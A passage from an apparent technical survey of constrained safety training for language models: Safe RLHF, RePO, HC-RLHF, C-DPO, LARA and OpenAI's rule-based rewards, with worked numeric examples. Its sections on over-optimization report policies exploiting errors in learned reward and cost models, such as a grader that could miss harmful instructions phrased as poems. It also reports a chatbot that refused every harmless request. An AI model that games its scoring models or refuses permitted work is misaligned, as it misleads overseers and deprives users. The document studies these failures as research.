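The analogy does not extend to the jump itself. Dai and colleagues' weights are too far apart to reveal a jump as narrow as Pac-Man's, and there is good reason to expect a gradual change instead. Eating any ghost in Pac-Man stopped being worthwhile at about the same weight, but prompts differ, so responses to them would probably change at different weights.

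Suppose that for one prompt, a harmful answer has a reward 2 points higher than a refusal and a cost 4 points higher. The two are equally good when ν is 0.5. For another prompt, the harmful answer has a reward 8 points higher and the same extra cost, so the two are equally good when ν is 2. As ν rises, the ideal policy starts refusing the first request before the second. Over thousands of prompts that switch at different values of ν, the share of harmful answers falls gradually.

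The KL penalty also smooths the change for each prompt, but only slightly. Dai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.1. If the reference model gives the harmful answer and the refusal equally often on the first prompt, the ideal policy gives the harmful answer 88% of the time at ν = 0.45 and 12% of the time at ν = 0.55. A user who sent only that prompt would see something close to the Pac-Man jump, even though the model's average behaviour changed slowly.

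### From every reply to the average

Dai and colleagues begin Safe RLHF with a strict constraint that every reply the model might give must have a cost of at most zero. In training, they instead use an easier limit on the average cost.

A limit on the average cost can still allow a harmful reply. If the cost model scores nine replies at −3 and one at +20, the average is −0.7, which is within a budget of 0. The batch would fail the lower budget of −3 used in later rounds. But if the nine harmless replies scored −6 instead, the average would be −3.4, and the batch would pass with the same harmful reply in it.

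The formula for the virtual reply shows that average cost is only loosely related to harm. Taken literally, the formula means that a reply with cost C has probability σ(C) of being harmful. The table applies this to three imaginary policies that all meet a budget of −3.

| Costs of the replies | Average cost | Expected share of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| All at −3 | −3.0 | 5% |
| Nine-tenths at −6, one-tenth at +20 | −3.4 | 10% |
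| Half at −10, half at +4 | −3.0 | 49% |

Dai and colleagues introduce the budget to control the probability of harmful replies. It lowers that probability, but a model can meet the same budget whether 5% or 50% of its replies are harmful.

Safety Gym also limited an average cost, but its costs were only 0 or 1, so no amount of safe driving could cancel a collision. In Safe RLHF, a harmless reply has a negative cost, which can cancel the positive cost of a harmful one. Dai and colleagues could have used costs of 0 and 1 too, but training would then have lost the differences between harmful replies that made the cost model better than a classifier.

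Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation" and demonstrate it with a model whose average cost was already below the threshold even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, because it already met the constraint. They and others have since proposed stricter constraints, but the average constraint remains a common starting point, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still formulates the problem this way.

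Beaver-v3 does not seem to have exploited the loophole on a large scale, since people found only 2.45% of its replies harmful. But the constraint did not guarantee this low rate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average constraint.

### Errors in the cost itself

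Even a limit on every reply would apply only to the predicted cost. Dai and colleagues trained a unified cost model on data from all the rounds to compare the three Beaver models on one scale. This model ranks 70.44% of pairs correctly and puts 85.83% of replies on the correct side of zero, so about one reply in seven is on the wrong side. A harmful reply with a predicted cost of −3 satisfies a limit on every reply as well as a limit on the average.

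The first-round cost model classified 95.62% of replies correctly, but later models classified only about 85% correctly. The drop is probably due to harder data, since the later rounds included successful attacks and obviously harmful replies had become rare. A cost model is therefore likely to look most accurate in the first round, when the policy's mistakes are easiest to recognize.

Errors in the other direction make a model too cautious. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to words such as "lock picking" or "dangerous" even in harmless replies, much as Llama 2-Chat could refuse a prompt because it contained the word "bomb". The paper proposes a rival cost model, so its criticism may be biased, but its own standard is strict and treats anything with a possible malicious use as unsafe.

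*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also objects that the comparison loss forces the cost model to rank one of two harmless replies as more costly. The label terms limit this problem by still allowing both replies to have costs below zero. But when the budget applies to the average cost, a reply with a cost of −8 lowers that average more than one with a cost of −3. The policy can therefore lower its average cost by making a harmless answer blander, and this can offset a harmful answer elsewhere. By the third round, most of the comparisons were between two harmless replies.

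Dai and colleagues also compared versions saved at different points in training, using the unified models and human judgments on a small set of prompts. They chose one that had learned enough without exploiting the mistakes of the reward and cost models. They chose versions of the methods they compared with Safe RLHF in the same way, so the comparison was fair. Because people decided when to stop, the finished model's safety depended on their decision as well as on the multiplier.

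Safe RLHF covers only conversations with one question and one answer, and Dai and colleagues leave longer ones to future work. Many of the prompts in BeaverTails come from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, but Ji and colleagues kept only the opening question of each, so the data lacks attacks that build up over several messages. A user could ask for a dangerous procedure one harmless-looking step at a time, and each reply could have a low cost even if the whole conversation did not.

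## Later constrained training: individual prompts, statistical guarantees and fixed penalties

Safe RLHF left several problems open. Harmless replies could offset harmful ones in the average, nothing showed that a trained model would meet the budget on new prompts, reinforcement learning took a lot of computation, and the multiplier could swing back and forth. Later researchers mostly worked on one of these problems at a time, often reusing the Beaver data or cost model.

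### Counting only the harmful replies

Peng and colleagues' Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a harmless reply counts as zero however low its cost is. If nine replies have a cost of −3 and one has a cost of +20, this raises the average from −0.7 to +2, which is over a budget of 0. The new average can be zero only if no reply has a positive cost, so limiting it to zero requires every reply to have a cost of zero or less.

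In each training batch, RePO updates the policy on reward alone for replies with a cost C of zero or less, and on (reward − λ × C) / (1 + λ) for the others. The weight λ rises in proportion to the average of max(C, 0), so it never falls, and Peng and colleagues cap it. It isn't a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense, because the theorem behind multipliers requires a policy strictly under the limit, and the average of max(C, 0) can't go below the limit of zero.

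The same change helps with policies A, B and C, whose rewards are 10, 5 and 4 and whose costs are 8, 3 and 0. If only cost above 4 is penalized, with weight λ, A scores 10 − 4λ, while B still scores 5 and C still scores 4. B is then the best policy at any λ above 1.25, although it is never the best under an ordinary fixed penalty.

Peng and colleagues trained two models and measured the share of safe replies with the Beaver cost model and with GPT-4.

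| Starting model | Training | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuning only | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO beat Safe RLHF in every comparison without lowering the average reward of either starting model. But GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of RePO's replies unsafe, so the method is far from enforcing a limit on every reply. Some of the gap between the columns comes from the prompts, since GPT-4 mostly judged replies to prompts from other datasets. The cost model also supplied the training signal, so its scores, like those of Meta's own reward models, cannot reveal the harms it misses.

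*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* mentions another approach, RAD (2026), which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average.

### A safety test on held-out prompts

A model can also appear to meet its budget by chance, because the trainer measures cost on only a sample of replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents HC-RLHF, a method that accounts for this sampling error in two stages.

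The method first divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, the policy has to satisfy a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ limit

K is larger when the designer wants more confidence or has fewer samples. The finished model then answers the m test prompts, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its true average cost:

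upper bound = average cost + t × (standard deviation) / √m

If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer might go back to the base model. Suppose the test replies have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 10, and the limit is 0. At 90% confidence, the upper bound is about +0.8 with 100 replies, so the model fails. With 4,000 replies, the bound drops to about −0.3, so the same model passes.

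The researchers ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, allowing a 10% chance of failure, and no run returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be about a 4% chance of 30 runs without a failure, so this is fairly good evidence that the rate is no higher than allowed. However, every candidate passed its safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject a bad model. In single runs on Llama 3.2 3B, both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

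The guarantee applies only to the average cost, so harmless replies can still offset harmful ones. It also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, an assumption the researchers acknowledge may fail when attackers adapt.

The cost model has a more basic problem. HC-RLHF trains it on comparisons alone, dropping the label terms that set the zero point of the costs in Safe RLHF. An average cost below zero then has no definite meaning, even if the t-test establishes it with high confidence. A developer could avoid this by having people label a few thousand test replies as harmful or harmless and calculating an upper bound on the harmful share.

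### The best policy in closed form

Safe RLHF adjusts the policy and the multiplier together, and much of its expense comes from the policy. With a KL penalty, however, the exact solution for ordinary RLHF also gives the best policy for any λ, with reward − λ × cost in place of the reward. Write s(y) for this combined score. For one prompt, the trainer wants the policy π with the highest average of

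s(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Now define another policy, which reweights the reference model:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(s(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

s(y) = β log(π_λ(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

If we substitute this into the first expression, π_ref cancels and the average becomes

β log Z − β × KL(π, π_λ)

where KL(π, π_λ) is the average of log(π(y) / π_λ(y)) over the replies of π. The policy has no influence on Z. The KL term is zero when π equals π_λ and positive otherwise, so π_λ is the best policy.

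Only λ remains unknown, and it is a single number. "Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation" shows that it minimizes

g(λ) = average over prompts of β log Z + λ × budget

The slope of g is the budget minus the expected cost of π_λ. As λ rises, the expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost within each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance is never negative, so raising λ never raises the expected cost. If one value of λ leaves the policy over budget, the right value must be higher, so a binary search will find it.

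The table applies the formula to policies A, B and C, with β = 2 and a reference model that chooses each policy a third of the time.

| λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 7% | 4% | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 17% | 22% | 5.4 |
| 0.72 | 42% | 21% | 37% | 4.0 |
| 0.75 | 39% | 21% | 39% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 58% | 2.3 |

Without the KL penalty, the cost drops from 8 to 0 when λ passes 0.75. With the penalty, the cost falls gradually as λ rises and meets the budget of 4 at a λ of about 0.72. Near the budget, the policy chooses B about a fifth of the time, because the penalty discourages it from dropping any option the reference model chooses.

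The slope depends on β. At β = 0.1, the coefficient used in Safe RLHF, the expected cost falls from about 5.5 to 2.5 as λ rises from 0.74 to 0.76. A designer setting λ by hand could hardly tell this from a jump, but a binary search can find a suitable value in that range.

For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute. The methods below get around this in different ways.

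### Constraints without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids computing Z. The rearranged formula expresses a reply's score as β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) plus a term containing Z that is the same for every reply to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so that term cancels. A trainer can therefore adjust the policy directly until its probabilities predict people's choices, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

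*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) adds a cost limit to DPO. For a given λ, the method (C-DPO) scores both replies in each existing pair as reward − λ × cost, draws a new preference from the Bradley–Terry formula, and runs DPO on the relabelled pairs. It then measures the cost of the resulting policy, adjusts λ and repeats. C-DPO avoids the instability of reinforcement learning, but it still needs a reward model and a cost model, and each new λ requires another training run.

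They tested it on Llama 2 7B with a budget of 0. The table gives averages over five replies to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts, scored by learned reward and cost models.

| Model | Reward | Cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

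Liu and colleagues call the last model optimal because it has the highest reward of those within budget, which is correct under the stated objective. But its costs vary enormously. If they are normally distributed, about 49% of its replies have a cost above zero, compared with about 13% for Beaver-v1. The real distribution may differ, but the C-DPO model's share is fairly clearly higher. Beaver-v1 stayed well under its budget, which left less room for harmless replies to offset harmful ones. C-DPO used almost the whole budget, as expected when maximizing reward under a constraint, and so left nearly as much room for this offsetting as the constraint allows. The reward comparison is also uneven, because Beaver-v1 started from a different model, Alpaca-7B.

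Two related methods simplify training further. SafeDPO (Kim et al., 2025) also treats the constrained problem as supervised learning, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. One-shot dualization (Huang et al., 2024) uses the closed form to find the multiplier λ before training, so training doesn't have to alternate between updating λ and updating the policy.

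Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) object in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the one-shot method assumes the ideal policy is attainable. A real network may not be able to represent that policy, so the λ that puts the ideal policy exactly on budget could leave the trained model over budget.

### Choosing among replies from a frozen model

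Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method in "Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation", doesn't train the language model at all. It has two stages:

1. **Calibration.** The frozen model writes several replies to each of a small set of prompts, and the reward and cost models score them. For any trial λ, weighting these replies by exp((reward − λ × cost)/β) gives an estimate of the expected cost of π_λ. A binary search finds the λ at which this estimate equals the budget.
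2. **Decoding.** When a user sends a prompt, the model writes N replies, and the program returns the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. This is best-of-N sampling.

If the safety requirement changes, the developer only has to repeat the search over λ. Methods that steer each token as the model writes can also use LARA's score, but the calibrated λ is then only a heuristic, because the closed form applies to whole replies. In experiments, LARA improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-N gave the best results among the decoding methods and came close to models fine-tuned directly on preferences.

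The paper treats best-of-N as a case where the calibrated λ solves the budgeted problem. This calls for some caution because π_λ samples in proportion to its weights, while best-of-N always takes the highest score. In the A, B and C example, π_λ meets the budget at λ = 0.72. At that value A scores 4.24 and C scores 4, so best-of-N returns A whenever A is among the candidates. With four candidates this happens 80% of the time, and the average cost is about 6.5, above the budget of 4.

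Real prompts have many possible replies with different scores, so the error is probably smaller in practice. A developer should still measure the cost of the replies that the program returns.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a stricter way to choose, scoring each candidate as reward − λ × max(cost − budget, 0). A reply that is under budget on one prompt then cannot offset a reply that is over budget on another. In the example, the program would pick B at any λ above 1.25 if all three were available. The researchers tested this on 80 prompts with ten candidates each. A human expert judged 76 of the chosen replies safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF, but the two methods also used different underlying models.

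### Stopping the multiplier from cycling

Li and colleagues worked on the swings that Stooke and colleagues had observed in Safety Gym. Their simplest example is a two-player problem in which one player chooses x to raise the product x × y and the other chooses y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players move in small steps at the same time, they circle the solution and drift slightly further from it with each step. The average of their positions can still be close to the solution even though the last position is not.

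The remedy is an optimistic update, which assumes that the latest change will continue. Instead of the current excess cost, the multiplier's update uses

2 × (current excess) − (previous excess)

If the excess has fallen from 3 to 2, the update uses 1, so the multiplier's growth slows before the cost reaches the budget. Over a run, these updates add up to the sum of all excesses so far plus the current excess, apart from a constant set at the start. The added current excess is the proportional term of Stooke and colleagues, with the same coefficient as the running sum, except that Li and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of the multiplier.

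They add a proof that if the policy can be any probability distribution, its last version approaches the exact solution, and the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor with each round. For a neural network, the last version approaches a region around the solution whose size depends on the errors in each update.

They also trained Alpaca-7B with the Beaver reward and cost models. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and had higher average reward than the ordinary method, which became less safe during training. But they had deliberately chosen large step sizes that make the ordinary method unstable. The experiment therefore shows that optimistic updates tolerate a poor choice of step size, which is useful when each training run is expensive, but not that they have an advantage over a well-tuned multiplier.

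### The case for returning to a fixed penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* drops the multiplier and trains on

reward − λ × max(average cost − budget, 0)

with λ fixed in advance. This is different from the fixed penalty that Dai and colleagues had compared with Safe RLHF, which was reward − ν × cost. Their penalty kept rewarding the model for lowering its cost even after the cost was acceptable, so a high weight made it too cautious. The new penalty disappears once the average is within budget.

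If the agent follows policy A with probability p and policy C otherwise, its reward is 4 + 6p and its cost is 8p. With a budget of 4, the penalty applies only when p exceeds one half. Above that point, the reward rises by 6 per unit of p and the penalty by 8λ, so at any λ above 0.75 the agent stops at exactly one half, with a reward of 7. An adaptive multiplier has to search for this solution, whereas the designer of a fixed penalty only needs to set a high enough weight.

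The seven fixed penalties that did worse than Safe RLHF are therefore not evidence against this design, and success with the new penalty would not show that the old one works.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also gives a guarantee. Suppose R_max bounds the absolute value of the reward. If the penalty weight λ is at least R_max / ε, the best policy under the penalty earns at least as much reward as the best policy within budget and exceeds the budget by at most ε. The proof assumes that the best policy within budget has a nonnegative reward. Learned rewards can be negative, in which case λ may have to be twice as high. Either way, the guarantee applies to the ideal policy, and the paper doesn't use R_max to set λ in practice.

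In experiments, the penalty weight λ still needed some tuning. At λ = 30, every reply was safe according to the paper's cost model, but many had low rewards. In theory, a high weight does no harm once the policy is within budget, but cost estimates are noisy during training, and a high weight heavily penalizes each apparent violation.

The paper's most informative test changes the penalty and the cost model separately. Human reviewers judged the replies of the four resulting models.

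| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty above budget | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty above budget | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new penalty alone adds 6 points of safety and the new cost model alone adds 11, but together they add almost 30, so the case for the fixed penalty depends heavily on the new cost model. The prompts came from the researchers' own dataset, which also supplied most of the classifier's training examples, so the test favours their design. The advantage was smaller in direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts, where people preferred the new model to Safe RLHF 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting a tie as half a win.

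The penalty also applies to the average cost, not to each reply, as the paper acknowledges. Its classifier gives costs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the border between safe and unsafe. If the budget is also 0.5, a model receives no penalty when half its replies have a cost of 0.05 and half have a cost of 0.95. RePO applies max(C, 0) to each reply, so it would penalize this model.

### Do cost models react to keywords?

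The new classifier is meant to avoid the Safe RLHF cost model's tendency to rate replies as unsafe because they contain alarming words. It was trained on 2,500 replies that people had labelled safe or unsafe, including harmless replies that contain such words. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored the reply 0.80, which is unsafe, while the new classifier scored it 0.05.

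The researchers also compared the two approaches on 1,000 labelled replies from the Safe RLHF test data. The Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 unsafe replies, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A classifier trained on the Safe RLHF training data flagged 22 safe replies and missed 8 unsafe ones.

These figures are hard to reconcile with other work. They imply that the Safe RLHF cost model is right 58% of the time, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 85% and 96%. Peng and colleagues found that a Beaver cost model accepted 91% of Safe RLHF's replies, while the one in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* accepted 9.4% of 1,000. The prompts differed, but probably not by enough to explain this gap. A misplaced threshold would also make the model flag nearly everything. The keyword problem is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

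The paper also argues theoretically that comparisons overwhelm the safety labels. Five replies have five labels but ten possible comparisons. If a safe reply repeatedly loses to an even safer one with a cost of −0.9, the comparisons can push its cost up to about +0.1, which wrongly marks it as unsafe.

This calculation counts each label once. In Dai and colleagues' published loss, every comparison has a label term for each of its two replies, so adding comparisons increases the weight of the labels at the same rate. With one label term per comparison, the best cost for the same reply is −0.45, which has the correct sign. The argument therefore doesn't show that the Safe RLHF loss is flawed, although a model trained with it may still make mistakes for other reasons.

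### When higher scores stop meaning better replies

All of these methods rely on learned scores, and a policy trained to maximize a learned score for long enough starts to exploit its errors. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to address this problem in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They studied rewards that combined several learned scores and looked for the point on each score beyond which higher values went with worse replies. These points depended on how the scores were correlated, so finding each one separately wasn't enough. They then used Lagrange multipliers to keep each score from going past its point.

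Safe RLHF takes the usual approach of limiting the cost and maximizing the reward within that limit, which assumes that more reward is always better. Moskovitz and colleagues limit the reward too, because they trust it only over a certain range. But finding where that range ends requires a better measure of quality than the reward scores themselves.

Over-optimization also appeared in the later constrained methods. Peng and colleagues had to scale the reward and cost terms carefully to prevent meaningless text that the Beaver models scored highly. Best-of-N decoding has the same problem because it also searches for the highest score. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* notes that adding more candidates may stop helping when the score models contain errors. A larger set of replies is more likely to include one that the models score far too highly.

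Using the same Beaver models for training and evaluation makes these errors hard to see. Peng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both did this with the first Beaver reward and cost models. Peng and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the replies, and it rated a much smaller share of them safe. Li and colleagues reported only the Beaver scores, so their results show that a policy satisfied its cost model but not that people would find its replies safer.

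The models trained with RePO, HC-RLHF, C-DPO and optimistic updates were also small, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict less in larger models, so the benefit of a better constraint might shrink with size. A larger model may also be better at finding the errors in a cost model, which would make an independent judge more important.

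## Rule-based rewards and safe-completions at OpenAI

Most of the methods that followed Safe RLHF were tested on small open models. OpenAI had argued for budgets when it released Safety Gym, but in its published work on commercial chatbots, it writes down how a model should respond to sensitive requests and builds that policy into the reward. It has described two versions of this approach, rule-based rewards in 2024 and safe-completions in 2025.

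### The chatbot that refused everything

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) first tried the usual method of training a reward model on human ratings. Annotators who knew OpenAI's policies collected four replies to each safety-related prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The first chatbot trained on these ratings had a perfect safety score, but it refused every harmless request in the test set.

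The chatbot had refused everything because of the mix of examples in the reward model's data. A reward model learns that refusing a harmless request is bad only if its training data ranks such refusals low. Only a third of the data on harmless requests included one, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. The safety ratings were only 1% of the reward model's data, but they were enough to make needless refusals score almost as well as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues replaced one poor reply to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, and the retrained chatbot no longer refused everything.

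Vague instructions caused subtler errors. For example, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. Whenever the policy changes, someone may have to relabel the old data or collect new ratings.

### Turning a policy into yes-or-no questions

The policy in the experiments covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It assigns one of three responses to each kind of request. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, meant for people at risk of self-harm, acknowledges the user's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help. The third response is to comply, including with harmless requests close to the policy's limits, such as classifying a hateful text.

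Mu and colleagues break the policy down into 21 propositions about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental" and "contains disallowed content". A grader language model labels each proposition "yes" or "no" based on the conversation, and the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a feature of the reply.

Language models are more accurate at answering narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology, than at rating a reply against a whole policy. Sparrow's designers had also asked about one rule at a time, but they asked people and collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 replies by hand and used them to refine the wording of the grader's questions. They chose a model trained only to be helpful as the grader because it was more precise at recognizing disallowed content.

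Five more features score how well the reply fits each of five classes: ideal, acceptable but poor in style, unacceptable, illogical and disallowed. Each class has its own combination of propositions, and the program multiplies their probabilities to get the score for that class. If the only requirements for an ideal reply were an apology and a statement of inability, and the grader gave each a 90% probability, the reply would score 0.81 for "ideal". The program then rescales the five scores so that they sum to one.

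The total reward is

total(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y)

Here r is a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, φ₁ to φ_N are the features, and w₁ to w_N are their weights. N is 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

### Fitting the weights

To choose the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts: an ideal one, two with flaws and one that is unacceptable. For a request that calls for a refusal, the flawed replies might be judgmental or change the subject, and the unacceptable one provides what the user asked for. Because the researchers ordered each reply with particular traits, they knew the correct ranking without asking annotators. The weights minimize a hinge loss, averaged over pairs of replies to the same prompt:

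loss = max(0, 1 + total(worse reply) − total(better reply))

The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1 point.

Suppose the reward model gives a good refusal 1.0 and a harmful answer 2.5, because it has learned only to prefer helpful replies. Without rules, the loss is 1 + 2.5 − 1.0 = 2.5. If the rules add 2 points to the refusal and take 1.5 from the harmful answer, the totals become 3.0 and 1.0, and the loss falls to 0.

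Smaller weights would also have worked. The loss reaches zero once the rules raise the refusal's reward by 2.5 points relative to the harmful answer's, and here they raise it by 3.5. Mu and colleagues discourage such excess with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during fitting. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that the rules should enforce safety preferences without changing the reward more than necessary, so that the reward model can still guide qualities such as writing style.

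The weights of a rule-based reward don't change once reinforcement learning begins, so the penalty is fixed. But fitting them beforehand removes much of the trial and error that the Pac-Man agent and Dai and colleagues' seven fixed penalties required. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop and needs about 300 prompts for each type of response. Designers can also check how the reward ranks held-out replies before they train a policy.

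Even when the replies are ranked correctly, how often the harmful answer appears also depends on the KL penalty. If the reference model gives the two replies equally often and β is 1, the ideal policy gives the harmful answer 82% of the time without the rules and 12% with them. At a β of 0.1, the ideal policy with the rules would almost never give it. The fit also covers only the kinds of reply the researchers thought to generate, and a policy in training may produce others.

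Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal reply down to −1 for disallowed content. Multiplying these weights by ten produced a model about as safe as the one trained on human safety data, with far fewer over-refusals. However, hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusals than fitted ones. Changing the ratio of prompts that call for refusal to prompts that call for compliance also traded safety against over-refusal. The choice of training prompts can therefore act like a penalty weight, although it is not part of the reward formula.

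### More helpful than human data, but less safe

The main experiment compares three models of about GPT-4's size: one trained on helpfulness data alone, one that also used human safety ratings, and one that used rules instead of those ratings. Members of the research team judged the replies without knowing which model produced them.

| Training | Safe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
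| Human safety data | 100% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, 2ab/(a + b), so it is high only if both are high. The model trained with rule-based rewards has the highest F1 score, but the model trained on human safety data is safer. F1 treats unsafe replies and needless refusals symmetrically, which is why the model with no safety data ranks above the one with human safety data. A developer who would accept at most 1% unsafe replies would have to choose the human-data model from this table, despite its needless refusals.

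The "safe" column probably makes all three models look safer than they are. The evaluators labeled 283 of the prompts as deserving an answer and only 70 as deserving a hard refusal, and the reported standard errors suggest that the column covers nearly all of them. If all the unsafe replies were to those 70 prompts, the rule-trained model failed on roughly 13% of them.

A test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, avoids this dilution. By the researchers' automatic metric, 69.34% of replies were safe with helpfulness data only, 96.03% with rules and 99.82% with human data. The corresponding figures from Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, were 85.67%, 95.19% and 98.76%. The rules closed most of the gap between helpfulness data only and human data, but they left about 22 times as many unsafe replies as human data by the researchers' metric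 and about 4 times as many by Llama Guard 2.

Measured over-refusal also depends on the test prompts. XSTest is a public set of harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a Python process. The human-data model answered 95.5% of the 198 relevant questions, while the rule-trained model and the model with no safety data each answered 99.5%. OpenAI's internal test set includes harmless requests close to the policy's boundary. On that set, the human-data model answered 84.40%, compared with 94.95% for the rule-trained model and 97.84% for the model with no safety data. XSTest alone would have understated the human-data model's over-refusal rate, at about 5% instead of 16%. In one example, that model refused to explain how to steal a base in baseball.

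The comparison may be somewhat unfair to human data, since Mu and colleagues corrected its most obvious imbalance but may have left smaller ones. However, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety data also cut over-refusals by about 16 percentage points in a medium-sized chatbot.

### One grader for training and testing

All of this depends on the grader. Mu and colleagues tested models of four sizes on their hand-labelled replies and averaged accuracy over all propositions.

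| Grader | Training compute relative to the largest | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.78% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.05% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.84% |
| Large | 100% | 93.63% |

The smallest grader is less accurate than random guessing. The largest is 96.87% accurate on disallowed content but 82.90% accurate on whether a reply fully answers the request.

Mu and colleagues trained chatbots with graders of different sizes. Over-refusals fell as the grader improved, but safety stayed about constant, so a safety score alone would not have revealed a bad grader. They think a weak grader mostly encourages refusal, which also keeps a model safe.

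Another weakness of the automatic evaluation is that it uses the same yes-or-no questions as the training reward. If the grader does not detect dangerous instructions written as a poem, a policy that produces such poems gets a high reward during training, and the evaluation then counts them as safe.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may be correlated, but point out that the test prompts don't overlap with the training prompts, that the test turns each probability into a yes or no and doesn't use the fitted weights, and that the grader is accurate on the hand-labelled replies. They also report human judgments and results from other classifiers.

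New prompts and a different scoring formula don't solve the problem, since the grader would still misread the poem. The accuracy figures are more reassuring, but the researchers had refined the grader's questions on the same labelled replies, none of which came from a policy trained to maximize the grader's score. The best evidence against the concern is the human evaluation, which ranks the three models by F1 in the same order as the automatic test. However, the judges were on the research team, so an outside evaluation would have been stronger.

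### Other ways to train from a written policy

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares replies according to written principles, and these comparisons help train a reward model. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harmful to the language model. They also argue that turning instructions into comparisons can lose some of the instructions, as happened with their own human ratings. A rule-based reward avoids this conversion by applying the rules directly during training, for example by penalizing the policy when it refuses a harmless request.

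Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches the policy to the chatbot itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant policy text, reasons about how the policy applies and answers. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The chatbot then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone, so it has to recall the policy, and is afterwards trained with reinforcement learning.

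Both methods make it easier to specify a norm in detail, but how much helpfulness a model should give up to follow it still depends on the reward or constraint used in training.

### Judging the reply instead of the request

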